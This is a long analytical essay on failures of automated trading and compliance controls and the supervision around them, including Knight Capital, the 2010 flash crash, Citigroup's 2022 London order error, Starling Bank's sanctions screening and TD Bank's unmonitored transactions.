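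These terms address several common worries about private auditors. Knight could not dismiss the consultant without the SEC's approval, and the consultant could not take other work from the firm until two years after the job ended. A private expert did the examination, with power from a public authority to insist on changes. Knight had not obtained such a review in the year before the failure, when it would have been far more useful.

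### Did supervision fail too?

The SEC dated Knight's breaches from July 2011, the month the rule took effect. Knight, one of the country's largest brokers, therefore had no working limit on its total exposure for more than a year, and the settlement does not mention any examiner noticing. Brokers had to write down their controls partly to help examiners, but Knight's description was incomplete the whole time. The SEC may also have added to the pressure on Knight by approving the exchange's new retail program on July 3, 2012, less than a month before the program began.

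An inspector could hardly have found the missed server, since the mistake was only five days old. But anyone who asked Knight to show what happened when the 33 Account passed its $2 million limit would have learned that nothing did, because the limit was not connected to the orders. Although it is fair to say that supervision failed before the event, this supports earlier and more practical inspection at least as well as it supports abolishing inspection. Knight's own staff had more time and better access than any examiner, and they also missed the unconnected limit.

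A common defence of late enforcement is that other firms learn from it. WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC*, a law firm's note, advised all brokers with market access to check themselves against the findings. It described the case as the SEC's first under the rule and noted that the agency had issued no formal guidance. Some findings went beyond what a broker would expect from reading the rule. The requirements to control how new code is installed and to deal with old code resembled a regulation the SEC had proposed but not yet adopted.

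Allspaw doubts that engineers can learn much from such a document. He argues that the SEC compared Knight's conduct with its rules but did not explain why people acted as they did, such as why the technician believed that all eight servers had the new code. He adds that words such as "reasonably designed" are easy to apply after a disaster, and that share trading has no independent accident investigator like the one for aviation. A reader replied below the article that the SEC had required limits at the point of market access years earlier, so hindsight was not involved. The reader is right about the missing capital limit. Allspaw's criticism is stronger on the installation of code, because a list of missing procedures tells other engineers little about how a careful person missed a server.

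Some of the lessons did spread. *Exchanges Bank on ‘Kill Switches’ to Prevent Future Trading Knightmares* (Flanagan, 2012) reports that exchanges were starting to add their own kill switches by December 2012, after an SEC meeting with the industry that October. In 2015, FINRA's *Guidance on Effective Supervision and Control Practices* advised firms to validate new code more than once before using it, watch it closely after installation, and have a way to disable it in very few steps. This advice would have helped Knight. But FINRA based it largely on its own examinations and investigations, so the SEC's settlement can be only part of the reason for it.

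Other firms went on making similar mistakes. On August 20, 2013, a year after Knight's failure, Goldman Sachs sent about 16,000 mispriced options orders in less than an hour because new software was configured incorrectly, according to the SEC (2015). The Star's *Goldman settles SEC charges over 2013 trading incident* (2015) reports that an employee lifted Goldman's automatic blocks, believing that he had the authority. The SEC had not yet published its findings on Knight, so Goldman's failure shows only that news of Knight's failure was not enough to prevent similar mistakes. Merrill Lynch is a better test of the Knight settlement's influence, because the SEC found that the firm's market disruptions continued for months after the settlement was published.

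## The flash crash of May 2010: a failure no single firm's controls could see

On May 6, 2010, US share prices collapsed and mostly recovered within about half an hour. The Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large companies, fell by almost 1,000 points and ended the day down 348. The official account of the crash mentions no broken filter and no program that ignored its instructions. No firm could have found the main weakness behind the crash by looking inside its own business, as Knight's managers could have found their unconnected limit.

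Staff of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures, spent almost five months reconstructing what happened. The summary of their joint report in MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) starts with one very large sale.

### From one large sale to shares at a cent

The seller was trading the E-Mini, a futures contract whose price follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. An investor who owns many shares can sell E-Minis to protect against a general fall in the market, which is quicker than selling each share. By 2:30 that afternoon, the Dow was down about 2.5 percent amid worries about European government debt. Standing orders to buy E-Minis had shrunk from nearly $6 billion in the morning to $2.65 billion.

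At 2:32, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-Minis, worth about $4.1 billion. The staff did not name the company, but many people blamed Waddell & Reed, a Kansas fund manager that said it had not intentionally disrupted the markets. The seller used a program that targeted 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, without regard to price or time.

That rule could speed up the selling even when no new buyers had arrived. If 20,000 contracts change hands in one minute, the program's target for the next minute is 1,800. If other traders then pass contracts back and forth until volume reaches 40,000, the target rises to 3,600. The same company had made a similar sale within the previous year, using manual trading and algorithms that took account of price and time. Selling the first 75,000 contracts that way took more than five hours. On May 6 the whole sale took about 20 minutes.

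High-frequency traders, whose programs trade in fractions of a second and seldom hold much for long, were probably among the buyers of the first batches. They built up about 3,300 contracts, near the most they normally held, then sold about 2,000 of them between 2:41 and 2:44. Volume rose, the fund company's program sold faster, and the price fell 3 percent in four minutes. Between 2:45:13 and 2:45:27, high-frequency traders bought and sold more than 27,000 contracts, about half of all trading, but added only about 200 to their combined holdings. The price dropped another 1.7 percent in those 15 seconds. By then the standing orders to buy were worth about $58 million, less than 1 percent of the morning's level.

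The fall spread to shares partly through arbitrageurs, traders who profit from price differences between markets. They bought cheap E-Minis while selling shares or funds that hold shares. At about 2:45, automatic pauses stopped many of the systems that normally offered to buy and sell individual shares. Some firms went back to trading by hand, but volume had risen nearly tenfold, and they could keep up with only some shares.

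Investors' orders to sell at any available price then reached "stub quotes", offers at absurd prices that market makers left in place only because they had to quote a price at all times. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities were priced at least 60 percent away from the 2:40 level. Some shares sold for a cent and others for $100,000. More than 98 percent of shares traded within 10 percent of their 2:40 price, but many of the orders behind the extreme trades came from small investors.

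### Why prudent firms made it worse

SEC staff interviewed the firms that had stopped trading, holding up to three or four interviews a day at the peak. Gregg Berman, who helped lead the work, recalled the firms' answers in a speech, *Market Participants and the May 6 Flash Crash* (Berman, 2010). Firms told them they had hit their limits on positions, risk and losses, and could not tell whether the prices on their screens were real. They could not trade safely if the data were wrong, and many did not want to trade even if the data were right. Some feared a catastrophe they had not yet heard about.

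Pausing was reasonable for each of these firms, and their controls were meant to make them do it. But when one firm stops buying, the others have to absorb more of the selling. Suppose ten firms would each buy up to 1,000 shares before reaching a limit, and investors want to sell 5,000. If six of the firms pause, the other four reach their limits after 4,000 shares, and the last 1,000 have no buyer at a normal price, even though all ten controls worked as intended. Berman used Procter & Gamble, the consumer goods company, to show how few buyers were left. Its shares were down 23 percent at one point, and $25 million of buying at that price would apparently have been enough to stop the fall. A minute later they were down 36 percent, and within five more minutes they had risen by over 25 percent.

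The high-frequency traders in the E-Mini also behaved much as usual. Economists who examined the trading records account by account found that 16 such traders handled almost a third of the day's volume while rarely holding more than 3,000 contracts, much as they had on the three days before. An alarm that compared each firm's conduct with its own past behavior would probably not have gone off.

Pre-trade limits like those in the later Market Access Rule would probably have let the fund company's orders through too, because the program split the sale into small pieces at market prices. The program had no controls for price or time, though the company had used such controls before, so it could have made the crash less likely on its own by choosing its software more carefully. But neither the company nor anyone else in the market could have known how many other firms were close to their own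 limits.

### The five-second pause

The Chicago Mercantile Exchange, the only place where the E-Mini trades, had a control called stop logic, designed to interrupt a chain of stop-loss orders. These are instructions to sell automatically once the price falls to a chosen level. When few buyers remain, one such sale can push the price down far enough to set off the next. IFM (2011), a financial education institute, reports that a sharp widening of the gap between the best buying and selling prices triggered the control.

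At 2:45:28, the exchange's software stopped all trading in the E-Mini for five seconds. Traders could still enter, change or cancel orders during the pause, and new buyers appeared. According to CME Group, which owns the exchange, trading resumed three ticks higher (a tick is the smallest step in price), and the E-Mini gained more than 40 points, or nearly 4 percent, in the next three minutes. The trade body FIA reports that CFTC staff found the gap between buying and selling prices quickly returned to normal.

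Buyers might have come back at such low prices anyway, so the timing alone does not prove that the pause caused the recovery. But the fund company's program still had about 40,000 contracts to sell, and it sold them by 2:51 while the price was rising. The recovery therefore depended more on buyers returning than on selling coming to an end.

Unlike a trading firm, the exchange could see every order in the contract, including how few buy orders were left, and it could stop everyone at once. A firm that pauses alone removes one possible buyer, but the sellers remain. When the whole market pauses, nobody has to be the only buyer while prices fall, and everyone has time to check whether the prices are real.

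This is the best result for an automated control in any of the American trading cases. No official intervened during those five seconds, and none could have acted in time. However, the software belonged to the exchange, which the trading firms did not control, so its success is stronger evidence for automation than for letting firms police themselves.

The pause also covered only futures, and the worst prices in individual shares came after it. The New York Stock Exchange had its own automatic pauses for individual shares, but investors could still trade those shares on other exchanges. Firms told Berman that New York's pauses worried them as a sign of trouble but did not prevent them from trading.

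### What took public authority

The CFTC needed only a few weeks to assemble the E-Mini records because they all came from one exchange. Shares traded on many exchanges and private venues, each with its own data format, so a dedicated SEC team needed three months, until mid-August, to put the records into one database. Even then, the team studied most events minute by minute rather than in milliseconds. The work established that buyers had disappeared from the futures market before they disappeared from the share market. Berman cited the delay in arguing for a consolidated audit trail, a single record of orders across all markets that the SEC had proposed that May.

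After the market closed, the exchanges and FINRA agreed to cancel every trade at least 60 percent away from the stock's 2:40 price. A single rule was better than a different one for each exchange, but traders could not have known it in advance. If a firm bought a share at 70 percent below the 2:40 price and resold it at 50 percent below, the rule would cancel the purchase but not the sale, and the firm would owe a share it no longer had. Firms said they withdrew partly because they feared this outcome. In September 2010, the SEC approved clearer standards for cancelling trades.

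Trading pauses for individual shares came sooner. From June 10, five weeks after the crash, all US markets had to stop trading an S&P 500 share for five minutes if its price moved 10 percent within five minutes. A more refined system, called limit up-limit down, later replaced these circuit breakers. It prevents trades outside a price band that moves with each share's recent price. According to the SEC, a pause lets the market adjust when the price has a real reason to move further. The exchanges and FINRA filed the plan in April 2011, and the SEC approved it on May 31, 2012 (Federal Register, 2016).

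The exchanges had the technical knowledge to write these rules but no power over one another, and an exchange that paused trading in a share on its own could lose that trading to a rival. CME Group (2010) praised its own guardrail, which had just worked, but also urged regulators to require similar pauses and uniform price limits elsewhere, abolish stub quotes, and set standards in advance for cancelling trades.

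### Side effects on August 24, 2015

The new safeguards faced a severe test on August 24, 2015, when fears about China's economy led to heavy selling as the US market opened. The Trade's *Market opening failures increased summer volatility* reports 1,278 trading halts. An SEC commissioner cited an estimate, reported by Markets Media, that about 85 percent of the day's halts were in exchange-traded funds, which hold baskets of assets and trade like shares.

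Many of the halts delayed the recovery instead of slowing the fall. *Key Findings on the SEC’s August 24 Data Dump* (Nadig, 2015) notes that SEC staff found 60 percent of the halts came while prices were climbing back from their lows. A fund that had fallen far below the value of its assets might have to recover in steps, pausing at each one. The SEC's *Cornerstone Analysis of Trading and Market Quality Metrics on August 24, 2015* (2017), which includes work by the consultancy Cornerstone Research, covers 462 funds. Trading halted at least once in 90 of them, including 50 where it halted more than four times and one where it halted 11 times.

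Cornerstone also compared three funds that track the S&P 500. Trading in one was halted twice, and after the first halt and before the second, the gap between its buying and selling prices reached more than 250 times its usual size. In the other two funds, the gap was about six times its usual size. The halts may have scared off traders, or a shortage of traders may have caused the halts. Cornerstone called its work exploratory and did not try to separate the two explanations.

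Another safeguard, the market-wide circuit breaker, did not trigger. It would have stopped all share trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 had fallen 7 percent. The largest fund tracking the index fell 7.8 percent, but the published index fell only 5.2 percent, according to SEC staff findings in Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility*. The New York Stock Exchange had opened only 38 percent of its S&P 500 shares by 9:35, and the company that calculated the index used the previous Friday's closing prices for the rest. Like a broker's filter, a market-wide safeguard can depend on a bad measurement, but its errors affect everyone in the market.

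The exchanges later changed how shares resume trading after a halt. One commenter quoted in the Federal Register (2017) expected the change to make repeated halts less likely. The halts of 2015 are a good reason to test and repair the price bands, but they do not show that the market would have done better if each firm had paused on its own, as in 2010.

### The dispute over the cause

CME Group rejected the idea that the fund company had caused the crash, noting that the company made less than 5 percent of sales in the steepest three and a half minutes of the fall and sold more than half of its contracts while the market was rising. Berman replied that the sale worked indirectly, by changing what other traders did over the following minutes. CME Group's figures are strong evidence against the simple story that one seller pushed the price down. They do not rule out Berman's explanation, which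 is plausible but harder to prove. Bart Chilton, a CFTC commissioner, took a middle view the day after the report came out. In *Crash Cart*, Chilton (2010) wrote that there was "no one culprit" and listed bad news from Europe and disappearing buyers alongside the large sale.

In April 2015, almost five years after the crash, the CFTC charged Navinder Singh Sarao, a trader in London, with spoofing, which means placing orders while intending to cancel them (CFTC, 2015). His software placed four to six very large sell orders a few steps above the market price and moved them when it moved, so other traders could see the orders but would rarely fill them. The orders made it look as if many more people wanted to sell.

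Sarao admitted the conduct in 2016 and agreed to a court order to pay more than $38 million. According to the CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016), his orders on May 6 made up 20 to 29 percent of all visible E-Mini sell orders. He admitted they contributed to an extreme imbalance between sellers and buyers. But his program cancelled them at 2:40 New York time, a minute before the steepest part of the fall began. They may have helped drive buyers away beforehand, but they could not have directly pushed the price down in the last five minutes of the fall. Fortune (2016) also concluded that broader circumstances had played a major role.

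CME Group (2015) responded to the charges against Sarao by saying that it and the regulators had analysed all the activity in its markets and concluded that futures did not cause the crash. That conclusion is hard to reconcile with the staff report, in which the collapse began in the E-Mini. It is also unclear why the analysis did not lead to earlier action against Sarao, who kept spoofing until 2015.

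Sarao's case is also an exception to the rule that no single firm could see the problem. On May 6, his software changed its orders more than 81,000 times, and only 81 contracts traded. The exchange and any broker handling his orders could have seen those numbers that afternoon and asked him to explain, though the numbers alone would not have proved wrongdoing, because honest traders cancel many orders too. In January 2020, a judge in Chicago sentenced Sarao to a year of home detention. He had already spent four months in a London jail, and prosecutors had asked for leniency because he had helped them identify other market cheats, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing* (2020).

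## Citigroup in London, 2022: warnings that a trader could dismiss

On May 2, 2022, a trader at Citigroup in London meant to sell $58 million of European shares and instead created a basket of orders to sell $444 billion. The whole error was on one trader's screen, whereas no firm could see the whole problem in the crash of 2010. Citigroup's software blocked more than half of the basket, and the trader cancelled the rest after $1.4 billion of shares had been sold. British supervisors had been criticising the firm's controls for years.

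Two authorities fined Citigroup's London brokerage and published long accounts of what went wrong. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) follows the order minute by minute, while the *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) goes back to 2018. The PRA is part of the Bank of England and supervises the safety and soundness of large banks and investment firms.

### How $58 million became $444 billion

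A client had asked to sell futures on the MSCI World Index, which tracks shares in many countries. Citigroup would take on the risk, so the trader wanted to offset part of it by selling European shares. A spreadsheet tool for listing the shares to sell was unavailable, so the trader entered the order directly into PTE, the desk's order system.

PTE had one box for an order's value in dollars and another for the number of index units. The trader typed 58 million into the box for units. Each unit was worth more than $7,600, so the order came to more than $440 billion. PTE split it into 349 orders, one for each stock, across 13 countries.

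The trader did check the total. PTE normally calculated this figure by multiplying the units by the index price, but the price feed was down and the software used minus one as the price. The screen therefore displayed -58,000,000, and the trader, who expected to see 58 million, carried on. Other fields displayed the correct value, but the trader did not look at them. It would have been much safer for the software to leave the total empty when it had no price.

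### What the controls stopped

PTE had hard blocks on any single order above $2 billion or 200 million shares. These stopped 58 orders, and the other 291 went to CitiSmart, the system that would trade them. CitiSmart rejected seven more because of missing data and market holidays. The FCA (2024) press release includes those seven in the $255 billion that Citigroup's controls blocked, although CitiSmart did not reject them for their size.

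The remaining $189 billion went to an algorithm that would sell it in small pieces over the rest of the day. Once selling began, other automatic controls suspended most of the orders, apparently largely because CitiSmart was sending messages too fast. The FCA's figures are rounded, so they do not add up exactly.

| Stage | Orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Basket created by mistake | 349 | $444 billion |
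| Stopped by hard blocks in PTE | 58 | $248 billion |
| Rejected by CitiSmart on arrival | 7 | $7 billion |
| Sent to the selling algorithm | 284 | $189 billion |
| Suspended after selling began | 242 | $163 billion |
| Still active when the trader cancelled | 42 | $24.6 billion |
| Sold | Parts of 283 | $1.4 billion |

Citigroup sold 24 times what the trader had intended, which makes its controls look poor. This was only 0.3 percent of the mistaken basket, but that figure makes the controls look better than they were, because nobody could have sold $444 billion of these shares that morning. According to the FCA, a block on orders above 95 percent of a share's average daily volume would have stopped every order in the basket, so each order must have been for about a full day's trading or more.

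The automatic hard blocks and suspensions still did a lot to limit the damage, because without them the algorithm would have had many more shares to sell. It also helped that the algorithm happened to sell slowly, and that the trader noticed the mistake after 11 minutes and cancelled the order three minutes later. If nobody had noticed, the algorithm could have kept selling the last $24.6 billion all day.

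An index of European shares outside the UK fell just over 4 percent within five minutes. Nordic shares fell further. Finextra's *Nasdaq Helsinki fines Citigroup for fat finger incident*, which includes the exchange's summary of its decision, gives drops of about 6.5 percent in Denmark, 7 percent in Finland and 8 percent in Sweden. Prices returned to roughly their earlier levels after about seven minutes. Citigroup lost $48 million, and other investors who sold then probably got poor prices too.

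### The block that New York had

The most serious gap was that PTE in London had no hard block on the total value of a basket. It tested orders one at a time, so 349 orders of just under $2 billion each could have passed the value test while adding up to almost $700 billion.

Citigroup's equivalent desk in New York had used a hard block on basket value since May 2013. Its limit was $4 billion in 2022, and the FCA concluded that the same block in London would have prevented the incident. Citigroup added one in London on May 13, 11 days after the error, so cost or technical difficulty is unlikely to explain why the desk there had gone nine years without it.

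PTE blocked orders above 95 percent of a share's average daily volume if they were going straight to an exchange, but not if they were going through CitiSmart's algorithms. Citigroup extended this block to the algorithms on the same day.

The limit of $2 billion per order was also far too high. It was about 12,000 times the average order in the basket that the trader intended, which was about $166,000. Citigroup cut the limit to $250 million within three days, much as Merrill Lynch had cut its own limits after the SEC began to investigate. The lower limit could not have replaced the basket limit, because 349 orders of $250 million would still total $87 billion.

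Another control suspended trading in a share if its price moved too far from its level when the order arrived. Staff had raised the threshold from 5 percent to 15 percent in March 2020, when the pandemic was causing large price swings. The change was reasonable at the time, but nobody reviewed it for more than two years. On the day of the error, the control suspended only eight orders.

### 711 warnings and one button

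Before the orders left PTE, a pop-up window displayed 711 messages about limits the orders had broken. The trader could see 18 at a time, so reading them all would have taken 40 screens. The PRA counted 65 messages about hard blocks, and the rest were soft warnings. One button cancelled the whole basket and another overrode all the soft warnings at once. The trader chose the override button without scrolling down.

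The most useful warning was at the bottom of the list. The basket triggered PTE's soft block for baskets worth more than $100 million, but the message was only that the system could not calculate the total because market data were missing. Missing data had also spoiled the trader's own check of the total a few minutes earlier, so two safeguards that looked separate failed for much the same reason.

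People tend to stop reading warnings that usually turn out not to matter, which is often called warning fatigue. There is some evidence of it on this desk. In November 2020, a trader closed a PTE pop-up about price limits and later explained that traders saw it frequently because of problems with market data and limit prices. *The Citi fat finger fines ... and UI design*, an analysis by the law firm Linklaters, suggests that traders may have learned from the window to dismiss warnings with a single click. This is plausible, but neither regulator published figures on how often traders did so.

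Citigroup could have checked whether traders were dismissing warnings out of habit. A simple count of overrides might have shown that the warnings no longer worked. In August 2020, the bank's internal auditors reported that nobody was checking whether traders' overrides of soft blocks in PTE were appropriate, and warned that mistaken orders could get through and disrupt the market.

Better-designed warnings would have helped, but probably not enough. After overriding the warnings, the trader saw a short final confirmation that gave the number of orders and their approximate total of $196 billion. The total was right and visible without scrolling, but the trader still clicked OK. Making traders type an order in again, as ESMA suggested, might have failed too, because this trader could have typed 58 million into the same wrong box. A hard block does not depend on a trader who already believes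 the order is correct to notice the mistake.

After the repair, Citigroup still relied a good deal on soft blocks. A mistaken $3 billion basket would fall under the new $4 billion limit, although selling less than half that amount in 14 minutes had disrupted markets across Europe. The tighter limits on individual orders might catch some of it, and an algorithm would normally spread the sale over hours. A firm that often trades large baskets has good reason not to block them all, but it then needs warnings that people read and someone to monitor the trading that follows.

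### The people who were meant to notice

CitiSmart produced 284 alerts within seconds, one for each order that exceeded $25 million. The team that normally monitored these alerts was short-staffed, with one post unfilled for a year, and was on planned leave that day. Eight minutes before the order went in, the team handed its work to a desk that usually monitored trading for outside clients.

The second desk did not pass on the alerts. It was busy answering clients' questions about the sudden fall in the market, calling other trading desks and searching the news for a cause. According to the PRA, the desk's own monitoring system displayed the alerts in a way that linked them to a single trader.

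A third team watched for signs of disorderly markets, but its software filtered out 226 of 234 alerts about suspended orders. The team emailed the covering desk at 9:31, about 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the basket. Nobody replied, and the team waited four hours before following up.

The trader found the mistake at 9:07, while checking that a junior colleague had recorded the client's trade correctly. The desk's risk system showed a rapidly growing position that would gain if shares fell, when it should have shown one that would gain if they rose. Cancelling the orders then took several attempts. Euronews (2024) quotes a Citigroup spokesperson who called the incident an individual error that had been corrected within minutes. That is accurate, but the trader who made the error also corrected it, without help from any of the monitoring teams.

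Nasdaq's Nordic exchanges quickly noticed the trouble and identified Citigroup as the largest seller. They called the person registered as its head of trading, who no longer had that job, and needed several more calls to find someone who could explain. According to Finextra's timeline, the exchange learned the cause about an hour after the trader had cancelled the orders, and only because it had contacted Citigroup. Nasdaq Helsinki later fined the firm's German arm €350,000.

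### What supervisors had told Citigroup

In its annual feedback in November 2019, the PRA told Citigroup that weaknesses in its controls were substantial and that it should look for similar problems across the whole firm. In August 2020, the PRA wrote to Citigroup and other firms about slow progress on trading controls. It stressed automatic controls that prevent errors and mentioned hard and soft blocks on large trades. Three months later, the PRA told Citigroup directly that the firm had too few preventive controls, including checks before trading.

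Each firm that received the August letter had to assess itself against it. Citigroup delivered its self-assessment in March 2021, admitting weaknesses on all 11 issues the PRA had raised and listing 59 actions to fix them. The PRA sent detailed feedback ten months later, in January 2022, three months before the error. Among other things, the PRA complained that Citigroup had not addressed how much it relied on manual controls, or how it would use past errors and near misses to decide what to automate first.

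Citigroup's internal auditors were also finding problems. In 2020, they tested 31 controls on the Delta One desk, where the error later happened, and found that only three were automated. They judged 61 percent of the controls effective. In two audits in September 2021, they found that electronic trading controls needed considerable improvement, and in one they called for wider real-time monitoring.

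Citigroup also had warnings from live trading. In January 2021, it turned off a redundant check in its order router, and a software bug also turned off the check for duplicate orders. Nobody noticed for four months. Then the router sent an exchange more than a million orders in a single share, at about 600 a second, and the exchange spotted the problem. The fault resembles the change that broke Knight's order counter. In another case, traders changed the limits in a system for quoting prices about 985 times without the required approval, and 31 of those changes increased the maximum size.

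Citigroup responded to much of this criticism. It fixed a large majority of the problems that its auditors and compliance staff had raised before the end of May 2022, and its internal auditors and an external consultant confirmed some of the repairs. But the PRA does not mention anyone, inside or outside the firm, asking why London lacked New York's basket limit, or say whether that limit was among the 59 planned actions. Either Citigroup had planned the limit and was too slow to install it, or its long and honest self-assessment had missed the control that mattered most.

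### Two accounts and two fines

The FCA fined the brokerage £27,766,200 and the PRA fined it £33,880,000, both after a 30 percent discount for settling. The FCA focuses on the day of the error and the faults behind it. It counts only one of its own earlier warnings against Citigroup, a public 2018 report on algorithmic trading addressed to the industry. The PRA covers April 2018 to May 2022 and treats the error as the worst of several incidents that Citigroup should have learned from.

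Someone who read only the FCA's account might conclude that Citigroup needed a better guardrail. The PRA's account raises the harder question of why years of criticism had not produced one. The PRA uses its repeated warnings mainly as evidence against the firm and does not examine whether its own supervision was effective. A penalty notice is not meant to do that, but the omission makes it hard to judge how much of the delay was the PRA's fault.

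Unlike Knight's fine, Citigroup's combined fines of £61.6 million were larger than its trading loss. They came two years after the error. There is also some reason to doubt that fines alone would have changed Citigroup's behavior, since the PRA had already fined several Citigroup companies £43.9 million in 2019 for other failures of systems and controls. The 2024 case was the PRA's first enforcement action under its algorithmic trading rules, according to the barristers' chambers 11KBW (2024), whose member Tom Ogg advised the regulator.

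Germany's financial regulator, BaFin, fined Citigroup's German arm a further €12,975,000, as announced in *Citigroup Global Markets Europe AG* (2024). The company had outsourced the monitoring of its algorithmic trading to London, but it remained responsible, according to Markets Media's *German regulator fines Citi for fat finger trades* (2024).

### Would stronger or faster supervision have worked?

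Four years of PRA supervision did not get Citigroup to introduce the basket limit, but Citigroup introduced it within 11 days of the accident. Opponents of outside oversight could fairly criticize the PRA for this, but it doesn't show that Citigroup would have done better alone. Its New York desk had known about the solution since 2013, and its own auditors had described the danger of unchecked overrides. Without the PRA, Citigroup would have had the same gap and less criticism of its controls.

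Lack of power does not seem to have been the PRA's main problem. It could impose fines, and it could order a "skilled person" review, in which an outside expert examines a firm for the regulator. It ordered one on the technology behind Citigroup's high-frequency trading, but only in November 2021, less than six months before the error. It could perhaps have barred the desk from sending large baskets until Citigroup had tested its limits, but that would have been drastic and hard to justify unless the PRA already knew about the missing block.

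Faster follow-up might have helped, but only if somebody had made a more specific request. The PRA's feedback dealt mostly with broad matters such as the "control environment", and a firm can make real progress on those while leaving a dangerous gap. A supervisor could instead have asked Citigroup to enter a $10 billion basket into a test copy of PTE and follow it until something stopped it. Citigroup tested its controls one system at a time and never followed a trade through all of them. The basket test would have taken little time and would probably have revealed the missing block, whoever ran it.

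After the error, the PRA ordered a second skilled person review, which covered the incident and the rest of the firm's controls on share trading. The reviewer found that Citigroup had taken good steps to prevent a repeat, but identified the missing controls and the poor testing. The review was useful because a firm that has just had an accident may fix only the fault that caused it. But the reviewer knew where to look, so the findings do not prove that the same expert would have spotted the gap a year earlier.

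Outside authorities also worked on trading venues' circuit breakers, which Citigroup could not fix. ESMA issued guidance on how venues should set them, partly because of the May 2022 crash, according to *ESMA puts forward expectations towards effective circuit breaker implementation*, a notice from Magyar Nemzeti Bank, Hungary's central bank. Better circuit breakers would limit the damage from a mistaken order by any firm.

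Citigroup made another input error in April 2024, when staff credited a customer's account with $81 trillion instead of $280, Fortune (2025) reports. Two employees missed the mistake, and a third caught it 90 minutes after it had gone through. No money left the bank, and Citigroup said that a payment of that size could not have been made. The problem extends beyond Citigroup. *FCA warns banks over trading controls and T+1 settlement risks* (Jakubowski, 2026) reports that the FCA told wholesale banks to strengthen their algorithmic trading controls after finding failures that had led to unnoticed gaps in monitoring and unintended trading positions.

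## Starling Bank and TD Bank: automated screening with large gaps

Citigroup's trader noticed the mistaken basket within minutes because a huge position appeared on the desk's risk system. But a gap in the software banks use to find criminals and sanctioned people among their customers can last for years without costing the bank anything. Starling, an app-based British bank, checked its customers against about 1 percent of the official sanctions list for five and a half years. TD Bank, the tenth largest bank in the United States, left 92 percent of its transactions out of its automated monitoring.

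### How screening works

Sanctions screening software compares a bank's customers with a list of people the government has banned the bank from serving. It checks names and details such as dates of birth, and scores how closely each pair matches. If the score passes a threshold chosen by the bank, the software raises an alert, and an employee decides whether the customer is the person on the list. For example, if the list includes an Aleksandr Petrov and a customer called Alexander Petrov scores 90 out of 100, a threshold of 85 would produce an alert, but a threshold of 95 would not. A lower threshold catches more alternative spellings but also flags more customers who aren't on the list.

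Transaction monitoring software checks payments for suspicious patterns using rules that banks call scenarios, such as one that flags a business for depositing unusually large amounts of cash. Analysts then review each alert and decide whether to investigate further or report the activity to the US Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), according to the Department of Justice's *Statement of Facts*. TD accepted that document as true when it pleaded guilty in October 2024.

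The software can only flag a payment it receives and has a rule for. Suppose a bank handles a million payments, 100 of them suspicious, and its rules catch half of those. Leaving aside false alarms, the bank gets 50 alerts. If the software doesn't receive 90 percent of the payments, and the suspicious ones are evenly spread, the bank gets five alerts. Its managers see a shorter queue and lower costs, just as they would if most of the suspicious activity had stopped. To tell the difference, someone has to compare the number of payments the bank processed with the number the software checked, or enter a test case that should trigger an alert.

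### Starling's short list

The UK government keeps a single list of everyone under financial sanctions. From July 2017, a mistake in its settings caused Starling's software to compare customers only with listed people who had UK citizenship or residency. The FCA, which fined Starling in 2024, counted 39 such people out of 3,088. Meanwhile, the bank grew from about 43,000 customers to 3.6 million. It screened them only once every 14 days, an interval it had kept from when it was much smaller.

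People with British ties were probably more likely than others on the list to want a British account, so the danger was smaller than the fraction suggests. But a sanctioned person could move to the UK without the authorities knowing, and Starling had told the FCA it accepted this risk. At least one sanctioned person opened an account between December 2019 and November 2023.

Starling's own compliance staff found the fault in January 2023, when they reviewed the whole screening process and noticed that the software had produced no sanctions alerts about individual customers for seven months. The bank corrected the settings within two weeks and then rescreened all 3.5 million active customers, which produced about 48,000 alerts. A full rescreening produces more alerts than routine checks, and most of these were probably false matches, but seven months with none should still have looked strange.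 Nobody was tracking the number of alerts, and Starling had no record of ever testing the software.

The FCA had seen part of the problem much earlier. In March 2021, after reviewing six new banks, it wrote to Starling that the bank was screening customers only against sanctioned people with known links to the UK, which went against the bank's own policy. It told Starling to bring the policy into line with its practice and to consider screening against more than the UK list. The FCA seems to have treated the narrow screening as a questionable choice, not realising that a software fault had caused it. In February 2022, it reminded thousands of firms, including Starling, to screen against the latest full list.

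So supervisors missed the incomplete list for more than three and a half years, and the fault lasted almost two years after they noticed its effects. Starling's staff deserve credit for finding the cause, but the FCA had already given them good reason to look.

### A restriction that engineers had not heard about

Because of the FCA's concerns about money laundering, Starling agreed in September 2021 not to open new accounts for high-risk customers until it had improved its controls. It then opened 54,359 accounts for 49,183 such customers.

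Starling's staff discovered the first breaches in July 2022. A control had failed to update, which let 294 people open new accounts after the bank had closed their old ones over financial crime concerns. The bank had previously reported 161 of them to the authorities as suspicious. Staff fixed the control within a day, but Starling did not tell the FCA for about five weeks. A wider review by compliance staff found thousands more breaches by December.

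A consultancy that Starling later hired found that nobody had told the engineers who had to change the software about the restriction. Senior managers disagreed about which of them was responsible for it. They needed to know whether the restriction was working, but some of the reports they received were about how to reduce or remove it. Breaches fell sharply after Starling introduced automated daily checks in 2023, but the bank did not report a month without any until April 2024.

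The FCA learned of the breaches from Starling, 11 months after the restriction began. It had good reason to watch the bank closely, having imposed the restriction because it doubted the bank's controls. Asking for a sample of new accounts in the first month would have been an easy check.

The FCA fined Starling £28,959,426, after a 30 percent discount for settling. It estimated that the bank had earned £900,000 from the customers it should have turned away. Starling Bank (2024) accepted the findings and apologised.

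### The payments TD did not monitor

TD's gap was far larger, and many people inside the bank knew about it. The Department of Justice found that between January 2018 and April 2024, TD's software failed to monitor 14.6 billion transactions worth $18.3 trillion, which was 92 percent of transactions by number and 74 percent by value. TD had left out transfers between accounts at the bank, most cheques, and all domestic payments through the automated clearing house (ACH), the network that American banks use for wages and bills.

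Most wages and bill payments are harmless, and US law lets banks monitor according to risk, so the percentages alone do not prove that TD was wrong to leave these payments out. But TD had not systematically reviewed the decision since 2008. When a regulator asked, the bank replied that it had always considered ACH payments low-risk, but it later could not find any analysis to support this, according to FinCEN's *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2024).

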